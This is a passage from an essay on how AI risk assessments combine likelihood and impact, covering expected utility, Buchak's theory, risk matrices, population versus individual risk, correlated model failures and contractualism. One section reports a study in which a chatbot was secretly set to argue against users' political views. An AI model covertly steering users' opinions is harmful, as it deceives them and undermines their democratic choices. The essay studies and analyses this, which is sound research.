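One defence of expected loss appeals to repetition. Suppose a regulator must approve 1,000 separate health advisers, all of design A or all of design B. With A, 10,000 people die each year. With B, there is on average one disaster a year, which kills 5,000 people. B kills fewer people than A in a year with at most one disaster, which has a probability of about 74%. Two disasters bring a tie, and there is an 8% chance of three or more. With 10,000 advisers, the chance that B kills more people than A falls to about 0.2%. This is due to the law of large numbers, which says that the average result over many independent trials is very likely to be close to the expected one.

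The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several objections to this argument. People make many important decisions only once, and it is unclear why the results of imaginary repetitions should guide them. Even a very high probability is not a certainty. The argument also requires the trials to be independent, which seems the most serious difficulty for AI. If all 1,000 advisers run on the same underlying model, one fault could affect them all in the same year. The regulator would then be taking a single gamble with a 1-in-1,000 chance of five million deaths.

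### Putting caution into the utilities

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a defence of averaging that does not need repetition. They assumed that a rational person's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
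- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when the person mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility.

The utilities need not be proportional to deaths. Suppose two managers each score the badness of no deaths as 0 and of 5,000 deaths as 1. To score ten deaths, each decides what chance of 5,000 deaths would be exactly as bad as ten deaths for certain. A manager who cares only about the average number of deaths answers 1 in 500. A more cautious manager answers 1 in 2,000, because she would accept ten certain deaths to avoid even that small a chance of 5,000. Design A causes ten deaths for certain, so its badness is 1/500 for the first manager and 1/2,000 for the second. Design B has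 a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 5,000 deaths, so its expected badness is 1/1,000 for both. The first manager therefore prefers B and the second prefers A, although both are maximising expected utility.

Expected utility theory therefore leaves much more room for different values than ranking by expected loss does. A defender could say that the formula is neutral and that all the value judgements are in the utilities. According to *Expected utility* (2002), on the economist John Quiggin's website, von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the numerical scale of these utilities had any normative significance. On this reading, the scores describe the cautious manager's preference for A but are not a reason to share it.

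This defence is good as far as it goes, but staff who fill in risk forms seldom work out utilities. They enter the number of deaths or dollars and multiply, which has the same effect as using the first manager's answer without asking for it. The completeness condition is also demanding. It requires an answer to every comparison, including those between lives and dignity that many people think they cannot make. And the managers are choosing on behalf of a million users, whose own preferences may differ. (How to combine different people's values is a harder problem.)

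Caution about disasters also can't justify an objection to design C. In any year, the chance that C kills more than ten people is less than 1 in 100,000, so both managers would probably prefer it to A and B. A critic who thinks it unfair to put the whole danger on 200 patients has to describe the outcome differently, perhaps as "two deaths among people who carried everyone's risk", and give that a worse score. The theory permits this, but if people can always redescribe outcomes to fit their choice, the four conditions no longer rule anything out.

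### Caring about the spread itself

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility theory, uses two coffee drinkers to illustrate a further problem. Both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing a second cup less than the first.

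The French economist Maurice Allais found choices that the theory cannot describe at all, at least while the outcomes are sums of money. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let nothing have a utility of 0. The first preference then requires

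0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁

and the second requires u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, which simplifies to

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅

Both cannot be true.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people with such preferences can be rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), which shares its title with Shrader-Frechette's book, Buchak proposes that a person has an attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities. To score an option, first arrange its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Let pᵢ be the probability of getting outcome i or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

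REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The score starts from the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a function such as r(p) = p², which gives improvements less weight than their probability, especially when they are improbable.

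For design B, let the utility be minus the number of deaths. The worst outcome is −5,000, and there is a 0.999 probability of improving on it by 5,000. Squaring 0.999 gives 0.998001, so

REU = −5,000 + 0.998001 × 5,000 = −9.995

Design B therefore counts as about ten deaths instead of five. Design A stays at ten because it has only one possible outcome, so the two designs are practically tied. Design C rises from 2 to about 2.8.

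The probability that two independent draws both turn out at least that well is p², so the score is the average of the worse of two draws. With r(p) = p³, it is the average of the worst of three draws, which raises B's score to about 15 and puts it clearly behind A. Using one draw gives the expected loss, and the score approaches the worst case as the number of draws increases. Ranking by expected loss and ranking by the worst case are therefore opposite ends of a single scale of caution.

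The result also depends on whether the developer applies the weighting to the total or to each user. If each user weighs their own danger by squaring, a 1-in-100,000 risk of death counts as almost 2 in 100,000. Adding these up over all the users gives about 20 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C. B is now much better than A, because being certain that only ten people will die doesn't reassure a user who might be one of them.

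### Objections to Buchak

People who use Buchak's rule can make choices that leave them worse off whatever happens. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, traces this to the rule's conflict with a principle close to independence. Under that principle, if two options have the same result when some event does not happen, a preference between them should depend only on their results when it does.

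Suppose someone values each dollar equally but, when scoring a plan, squares the probability of getting at least each amount. They will get $200 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they can choose between $100 and an 80% chance of $140. Before the toss, planning to take the $100 scores 125 and planning to take the gamble scores 128.4, so they would pay a dollar to switch from the safe plan to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the gamble scores only 89.6 and the sure $100 scores 100, so they pay another dollar to switch back. They end up with $199 on heads or $98 on tails, when keeping the safe plan throughout would have given them $200 or $100.

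They could avoid this by thinking ahead and refusing to pay the first dollar. But Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that thinking ahead undermines the theory in another way. On common assumptions about planning, rational people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices, and Buchak's theory then gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory. For example, a regulator who squares probabilities and judges 10,000 advisers of design B one at a time counts each as ten deaths. If she judges their combined total, the worse of two draws comes to about 5.9 deaths per adviser, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. (This again requires the advisers to fail independently.)

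*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) identifies a related problem. Buchak developed her theory for small, isolated choices like Allais's, but it is meant to apply to a person's whole situation. On one natural description of Allais's gambles in that wider setting, its model is risk-seeking.

Buchak has replied that such criticisms do not refute the theory, though some reveal drawbacks. If the critics are right, rationality requires people to average utilities, and doing so does not favour some values over others. But that would not justify a developer in averaging deaths, because the developer would still have to decide whether 5,000 deaths are 500 times as bad as ten or 2,000 times as bad, and the critics' view does not determine which.

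### When the odds are unknown

Expected utility theory and Buchak's alternative both need probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which people seem not to use any. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. If a winning bet pays $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

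Design B raises the same issue if its 1-in-1,000 figure is uncertain. Suppose the developer's experts think the chance of the fault is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.5 and 25. One cautious rule uses the most pessimistic probability the experts consider possible, which makes B worse than A. A milder rule averages the best estimate and the most pessimistic one according to how much the developer trusts the best estimate. With a trust of t between 0 and 1, B scores

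5t + 25(1 − t)

This is less than A's ten deaths only if t is more than 0.75. The right value of t depends partly on how good the evidence is, but also on how much the developer minds being wrong.

The philosopher Adam Elga has objected that people who reason in this way can turn down free money. Suppose someone knows almost nothing about whether a certain claim is true. One bet pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false, and a second bet reverses these terms. A person who judges each bet by its most pessimistic probability may reject both, although taking both guarantees a $5 profit. This is a real drawback, though it is easier to avoid when someone sees both bets together. A regulator who reviews AI products one at a time may not see such combinations.

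Worst-case rules are simpler and more extreme because they ignore probabilities. Abraham Wald's rule, which would have the assessor call a model unsafe whenever its danger is unknown, ranks design A first because at most ten people can die under it. It ranks A above C because all 200 patients could die in one year under C. If the patients' risks are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept eight more deaths a year on average to avoid it.

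However, someone has to establish that the risks are independent. If the patients all rely on the same paragraph of medical advice, a mistake in it might kill all of them or none. C would then have a 1% chance of 200 deaths. Its expected loss would still be 2, but the worst case would no longer be negligibly unlikely. Considering worst cases gives some protection against wrongly assuming that risks are independent.

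Precautionary principles often work like worst-case rules that apply only under certain conditions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argues that people should prepare for the worst when they have little reliable information about probabilities, when they care relatively little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and when the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The worst case also has to be realistic. These conditions address the complaint about C if the risks are independent. But people still have to agree on which outcomes are unacceptable and which gains they can do without. Sunstein's objection also applies, because refusing all three designs would leave some users without advice that might have saved them.

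### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a formula. The matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. The designer colours each cell green, yellow or red, for low, medium or high priority. The World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) both use matrices.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

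Suppose an organisation measures likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. Risks that are high on both scales are red, and those that are high on only one are yellow. A risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.45 is yellow, while one with 0.51 on both scales is red. But the yellow risk has an expected loss of 0.405, and the red one has an expected loss of only about 0.26.

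The errors are worst when the more severe risks are less likely, as they often are. In an extreme case, likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is then green and has an expected loss of about 0.14, while one with a likelihood of 0.15 and an impact of 0.6 is yellow and has an expected loss of 0.09. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless", because every yellow risk in this case has a smaller expected loss than every green one, and the staff would do better choosing at random.

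Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. More severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still put the real infections in the right order, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. It made an error only when Vatanpour and colleagues added invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that organisations may keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions. The study shows that the worst case does not always happen, but one data set with no high risks cannot show how often it does.

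Organisations can reduce the errors by colouring the cells more carefully. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three conditions from Cox's article. Every red risk must have a larger expected loss than every green one. A small rise in likelihood and impact must not take a risk straight from green to red. As far as possible, risks with equal expected losses should have the same colour. For a three-by-three matrix with evenly spaced bands, only one colouring meets all these conditions. The lowest row and the leftmost column are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. Organisations seem to have paid little attention to these conditions, as most of the oil-industry papers in a review described by the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* had inconsistent colouring.

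But Cox's conditions take expected loss as the standard of correctness. If the lowest row is green, anything in the lowest likelihood band gets the lowest priority, however bad it would be, so Design B would be green. A board that worries about disasters has good reason to colour Design B's cell yellow or red. Doing so would reflect a different value judgement from the one in Cox's standard, not a logical mistake.

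### Multiplying ranks

Some organisations number the likelihood and impact bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Murphy and Matthews's formula for AI risks does this before adjusting for controls. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the numbers are only ranks. A 4 is more than a 2, but not necessarily twice as much, just as the runner who comes fourth in a race has not necessarily taken twice as long as the one who comes second.

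If each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, a risk with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 3 has the same expected loss as one with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1, because 10³ × 10³ equals 10⁵ × 10¹. But multiplying the ranks gives 9 for the first and 5 for the second. A rare catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 also has this expected loss and scores 5. A risk with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 scores 6, higher than the catastrophe, although its expected loss is a tenth as large.

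On such a scale, adding the ranks would give the right order, because adding the exponents multiplies the quantities. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, adds its ranks. Krisper also describes scales that start at 0 instead of 1. If an organisation multiplies the ranks on such a scale, a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band scores 0, the same as no risk at all. This can happen even if nobody believes that rare catastrophes are unimportant.

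### Faults that no values could justify

One way to tell a technical fault from a value choice is to ask whether anyone with a coherent view of harm would want the result. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting where almost nobody would. Suppose a weather service issues a warning only if at least one level of severity has a probability of 10% or more. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would not lead to a warning, but a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would.

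The first forecast is more threatening at every level. It gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, compared with 11% in the second, and only the first includes any chance of severe or extreme rain. Anyone who thinks more rain is worse should agree, however cautious they are. Taggart and Wilke correct the problem by using categories such as "moderate or worse", which add together the probabilities of all outcomes at least that severe. A developer could make the same mistake by listing ten separate ways in which a health adviser might kill someone and rating each one "rare".

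Cox's example with 0.9 and 0.45 is nearly as clear. Someone might defend the matrix by saying that impact matters much more than likelihood, so 0.51 on both scales is worse than a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.45. But the matrix also ranks a likelihood of 0.45 and an impact of 0.9 below 0.51 on both, which this person should reject. The two ratings make sense together only to someone who thinks that harm rises sharply just above the dividing line and barely grows after that. It would be a strange coincidence if harm behaved that way around a line somebody drew at the halfway point.

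Another of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, is less clear. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the first leak medium and the second high, although the first releases 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper treats this as an error, and it is one if the harm depends on the total amount leaked. But if the soil can absorb an ounce at a time, while ten pounds at once would reach a stream, the military rating may be right. Judging the rating requires deciding how much a polluted stream matters, which is a value judgement, as well as establishing whether the fuel would reach the stream, which is a factual question.

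Krisper proposes replacing matrices with numerical estimates of how likely each size of loss is. Design A has a 100% chance of exactly ten deaths. Design B has a 0.1% chance of 5,000 deaths. Design C has about an 87% chance of at least one death and almost no chance of more than ten. These figures show a board what kind of danger it is accepting, which a single score would not show. The board must still choose between the designs, and it may not have the reliable probabilities it needs.

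### Rules in current AI frameworks

NIST, ISO and the EU don't specify how to combine likelihood with impact, so whoever turns their guidance into a method has to choose how. Many multiply the two. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how likely benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare language models, are to mislead their users. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, they built on NIST's process to score 26 benchmarks, multiplying severity by likelihood, "as is commonplace in risk management".

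McGregor and colleagues divide severity into four equal bands between 0 and 1, so a failure that makes a benchmark completely useless counts for only about four times as much as one near the top of the mildest band. If each band stood for a tenfold increase, the worse failure would count for about a thousand times as much. They are more cautious about likelihood and assume that each failure is certain to happen until the benchmark's makers have done something to prevent it.

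Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, adopt expected loss openly. They define AI risk as the "expected magnitude of harm" and propose a system that continually estimates it and keeps it within a budget. With a budget of ten deaths a year, all three health advisers would pass, including the one that might kill 5,000 people. With a budget of four, only C would pass. As they say, their definition is consistent with those of ISO and NIST, but so are the other rules. They acknowledge that someone has to specify how to measure harm and how large the budget should be.

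Other parts of AI governance are closer to worst-case rules. NIST's advice to halt development when catastrophic risks are present does not depend on multiplying likelihood by impact, and neither do the EU's outright bans.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) criticises risk managers for imposing heat maps and symmetric matrices on AI developers, who already have better quantitative tools. The paper instead borrows value at risk from finance, which is the loss that an organisation has a chosen probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. At 99%, the value at risk is ten deaths for design A and six for C. For B it is zero, because B kills nobody in 99.9% of years, so the design with the worst possible disaster looks the safest. If the developer chooses 99.95% instead, the figure for B rises to 5,000.

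## What do per-person measures of harm leave out?

Many safety rules limit the risk to each person. For example, a regulator might permit a hazard as long as nobody's chance of dying from it exceeds one in a million a year. People can compare such a limit with risks they already run, and it offers everyone the same protection. But the limit doesn't account for how many people use a product. If an AI system exposes each of a billion users to a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, it meets the limit and kills about 1,000 people a year.

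### One in a million

In *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005), the legal scholar Matthew Adler describes how widely US agencies rely on such limits. The EPA lists a cancer-causing substance as hazardous waste if dumping it in an unregulated landfill would give highly exposed people more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The FDA has traditionally applied its one-in-a-million standard to some substances in food. OSHA has generally acted on workplace toxins that give any worker a risk above 1 in 1,000. Congress wrote the one-in-a-million figure into the Clean Air Act in 1990, but agencies adopted several of the other limits without its explicit instruction.

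Adler compares three hazards that each give everyone exposed a 1 in a million risk of death. A waste dump affects 10,000 people and will almost certainly kill nobody. A workplace toxin affects a million people and will kill one on average. A chemical in drinking water affects 100 million people and will kill about 100. A limit on individual risk treats all three alike. Agencies sometimes look instead at population risk, the number of people a hazard is expected to harm, but they do this mostly for accidents.

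The number of people exposed matters especially when a single repair protects all of them, as is often the case with software. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to remove a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each user. At the official rate of about $13 million per death prevented, removing that risk for a year is worth about $13 per user. The repair would cost $1 per user if there were a billion users, but $100,000 per user if there were only 10,000, which is hard to justify.

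Agencies also tend to measure one source of danger at a time. In *Risk Equity* (2008), Adler points out that someone living beside a waste dump may have a low overall risk of cancer even though the dump alone takes them over the limit. Conversely, a person who uses fifty AI products, each just within a limit of one in a million, may face a total risk of nearly one in 20,000.

Adler also objects to the kind of probability that agencies use. It is usually a frequentist probability, which is a frequency such as the proportion of people who die after swallowing a certain amount of a chemical. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief based on all the evidence a person has.

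The frequency of a harm depends on which group one counts. A woman who asks a chatbot about her symptoms is one of its users, of whom one in a million may die of bad advice each year. She may also be in the much smaller group of users with a rare illness, of whom one in 100 may die that way each year. Both figures could be correct, and neither is the only correct measure of her risk.

Frequencies are also awkward when scientists disagree about how a hazard works. Suppose toxicologists think there is a 50% chance that a chemical is harmless at low doses and a 50% chance that it kills 1 in 100,000 people. If 100 million people drink it, it will kill either nobody or about 1,000 people. A Bayesian regulator would count this as 500 expected deaths, although nobody thinks exactly 500 people will die. Adler thinks regulators need this kind of figure to choose well, because choosing well means giving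 each possible outcome the weight they believe it deserves. He therefore wants agencies to use Bayesian population risk, or another measure that accounts for the number of people exposed.

Treating probability as a degree of belief seems right for new AI systems, which often have no record to calculate a frequency from. But outsiders can check a frequency more easily than a belief. If a developer estimates the risk of its own product, its hopes may influence the estimate, so a regulator would want to know how other people judged the same evidence.

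### When everyone fails together

Population risk, the expected number of deaths, also leaves out how likely it is that many people die at once. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. If their risks are independent, then on average one person dies. There is a 37% chance that nobody does, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in nine million. Now suppose that they all depend on one system, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that kills everyone who uses it. Each person's risk is still 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die.

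An assessor who records only individual risk and expected deaths will give both situations the same entry. The situations differ in how correlated the risks are, meaning how far harm to one person tends to go with harm to the others. Hospitals whose triage tools share a model could all make the same mistake on the same morning, as with the 1,000 health advisers that shared one model.

A model shared by many organisations can do harm even if it never breaks down. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being wrongly rejected by every one. If all ten use the same software, and it always judges an applicant the same way, the chance is 10%. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so assessing any one employer would not reveal the problem. Jon Kleinberg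 and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that competing firms can also make worse hires overall when they use the same algorithm than when each relies on its own less accurate judgement.

Buying from different suppliers may help less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

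Correlation between people's risks is not always bad. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016), Rheinberger and Treich retell a puzzle by economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that all survive. Each person has a 25% chance of dying either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. But the US president and vice-president travel separately, because the country could otherwise lose both at once. To decide whether to separate people's risks, one has to know what the group's survival is worth beyond the lives of its members.

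### Keeney's conflict

People who worry about per-person measures often want both to share the danger fairly and to prevent disasters. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these aims can conflict.

Suppose Ann and Ben do dangerous work. Under one plan, Ann is certain to die and Ben is certain to live. Under another, each has an independent 50% risk of dying, so there is a 25% chance that both live, a 50% chance that one dies and a 25% chance that both die. On average, one person dies under either plan.

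Let b(1) be how bad one death is and b(2) how bad two deaths are, with no deaths counting as 0. The first plan scores b(1). The second scores ½b(1) + ¼b(2). Someone who prefers the second plan because it is fairer, but whose score depends only on the number of deaths, must therefore hold that

½b(1) + ¼b(2) < b(1)

which simplifies to

b(2) < 2b(1)

On this view, two deaths at once must be less than twice as bad as one. A person who is averse to catastrophe thinks they are more than twice as bad, so no one can consistently hold both views.

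The conflict also arises with less extreme plans. If the risks are independent, and Ann's is 90% and Ben's is 10%, the probability that both die is 9%. It rises to 21% when the risks are 70% and 30%, and to 25% when each is 50%. Every step towards equality makes it more likely that both die.

One way to avoid this problem is to drop the assumption that the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends Keeney's result to linked risks. The table shows how linking the risks can affect Ann and Ben.

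| Plan | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is the certain victim | 100% | 0% | Always 1 |
| One coin decides which of them dies | 50% | 50% | Always 1 |
| Each has a separate coin | 50% | 50% | 0 (25%), 1 (50%) or 2 (25%) |
| One coin decides for both together | 50% | 50% | 0 (50%) or 2 (50%) |

If one coin toss decides which of two people dies, they face equal risks and cannot both die. So equalising risks doesn't have to widen the spread of possible death tolls, though it may. In one of Bernard and colleagues' examples, one person has a 50% risk of dying and another has an independent 25% risk, so the probability that both die is 12.5%. If a new policy gives each of them a 37.5% risk, that probability could be anywhere from zero to 37.5%, depending on how the policy links their risks.

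A person can want equal risks and also dread catastrophes if they score more than the number of deaths. Choosing which of two people will die and tossing a coin to decide both lead to exactly one death, yet most people would think the coin fairer. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) treats the number of deaths, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the outcome as separate matters. Anyone who does this has to decide how much extra danger a fairer process is worth.

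People also disagree about which kind of fairness counts. Adler argues for equality in how people's lives actually turn out, rather than in their chances beforehand. On that view, a policy that merely changes which people die, and not how many, has not made society more equal, even if it evens out the risks. But the plan with the most equal outcomes for Ann and Ben is the one in which they live or die together, which is also the most catastrophic. (Adler would weigh equality against people's overall well-being, so he need not choose that plan.)

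Surveys offer regulators little help. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks that would cost one life on average. A majority were averse to catastrophe. But of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, only three show this aversion. Thirteen show a preference for the option with the wider spread of possible death tolls, and three are mixed.

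The wording of these surveys can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. When the options were described by how many people would die, 78% chose a gamble that might save everyone or no one, but 72% chose to save 200 people for certain when the same options were described by how many would live. Most of the surveys also concern fewer than 1,000 hypothetical deaths, so they are weak evidence of what people would want from a regulator whose decision could affect millions.

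### Harm to elections and public debate

Each harm discussed so far has a victim who could in principle be named. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) that AI can also cause societal harm, which damages an interest of society as a whole, such as democracy or the rule of law. For example, if AI is used to secretly influence voters, some may never notice and others may be happy with their new opinions, but everyone has to live under the government those voters elect.

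A legal system that relies on injured people to complain may miss such a harm entirely. Smuha therefore borrows from environmental law, which faces a similar problem with air pollution. She proposes public monitoring of AI's effects on society, impact assessments open to public comment, and rights to get information and go to court without having to prove individual harm.

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) complain that current rules mostly concern harm to individuals. This is overstated for the EU's AI Act, which counts harm to "society as a whole" among the systemic risks of advanced models. The paper lists seven kinds of risk to democracy, including surveillance that discourages dissent and governments' growing dependence on a few AI companies. It also proposes a severity score for incidents that combines the judgements of different groups, though nobody has yet tested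 it on real cases. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that some of these harms, such as the erosion of civic trust, may resist measurement, so Kaminski's warning that officials tend to leave out what they cannot count is especially relevant to them.

Societal harm is hard to measure per person, even if all of it is ultimately harm to people. An election, for example, may matter only for what it does to people, but nobody can say in advance who will be worse off under the wrong government, or by how much. Dividing the damage by the number of citizens would give a figure that nobody could check.

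A recent experiment shows how different the same effect can look for one person and for a country. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, let registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on a universal basic income whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

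The hidden arguments moved opinion on a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 95% interval for the hidden effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. The hidden arguments shifted a more sensitive index of three questions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant.

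The effect was small partly because the topic rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. This affects how to interpret earlier experiments, most of which paid people to discuss a political topic. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had already proposed considering how many voters receive a message as well as how many accept it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because Velez and colleagues found that people whose conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

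For any one user, a 1% chance of changing their mind about a policy is hardly a harm, and a hospital-style table of severity levels would put it in the lowest band. But suppose 10 million voters are evenly divided over a referendum, and the owner of a chatbot wants a yes. If everyone uses the chatbot, and it wins over 1% of the 5 million who oppose the measure, 50,000 people switch sides and the margin changes by 100,000 votes. If only a fifth of voters use it, the margin changes by 20,000. Most elections are not close enough for a shift of this size to decide them, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million.

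A small average effect can matter a great deal when it pushes many people the same way and a narrow margin decides the result. If a hundred chatbots had slight, uncorrelated biases, these would largely cancel out, but one company's instruction to a popular chatbot would push its users in the same direction. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, although they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. They also found that users rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

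The chatbot's effect on opinion was about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably voters see a candidate, and few people think such advertisements endanger democracy. Anyone who minds the chatbot more than the advertisements must object to something besides the size of the effect, perhaps the secrecy or one company's power over what millions of people read. An assessor who records only the average change in opinion leaves out both concerns.

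### Claims that belong to persons

These examples seem to favour adding up harms across people, but contractualists disagree. They hold that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person may object only on their own behalf. They therefore compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding up the complaints on each side.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that an accident has trapped a technician, Jones, in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. The station could rescue him at once by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If the station adds up the viewers' disappointment, then with enough viewers the total outweighs Jones's pain, and he must wait. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has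 a complaint nearly as serious as his.

Johann Frick applies this way of thinking to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children would die, but Frick thinks it would be permissible for doctors to choose the second vaccine, because the gamble is in every child's interest. It would be different if the doctors knew which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect, because those children would have a much stronger complaint against it than the others would have against the first vaccine.

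Individual risk can explain the difference between the two cases, but population risk cannot, because the expected number of deaths is 1,000 in both. This is a serious argument for per-person measures, and it fits the common feeling that building a product is worse when its danger falls on a few known patients than when everybody shares it.

The argument depends heavily on what people know. Suppose a cheap blood test would identify the 1,000 children. Before the test, every child's risk is 1 in 1,000. Afterwards, those 1,000 face certain death and the rest face no danger. If the doctors skip the test, the second vaccine stays acceptable. An AI developer could similarly keep every user's estimated risk low by never checking whether its system's errors fall mainly on people with one illness. A contractualist can reply that people are entitled to a reasonable effort to find out. That is plausible,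 but someone then has to decide how much effort is reasonable.

Contractualism also does not lead directly to a limit such as one in a million. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), Adler looks for support for low fixed thresholds in the major moral theories and finds little. In one of his examples, a man seeking thrills exposes someone else to a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. The risk is below most official limits, but if the bomb goes off, the man has surely wronged his victim. A driver on the way to work may impose a larger risk on pedestrians without doing anything wrong. It seems to matter whether the benefits justify the risk, and a fixed limit does not take benefits into account. Adler considers it unsettled what contractualist views imply for risk regulation.

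Adler allows a practical defence of such limits. Officials have little time, and a simple cut-off saves them from analysing every trivial hazard. Some limits may be worth having for that reason, though he finds no good method for telling which.

### Whose risk, and how many people

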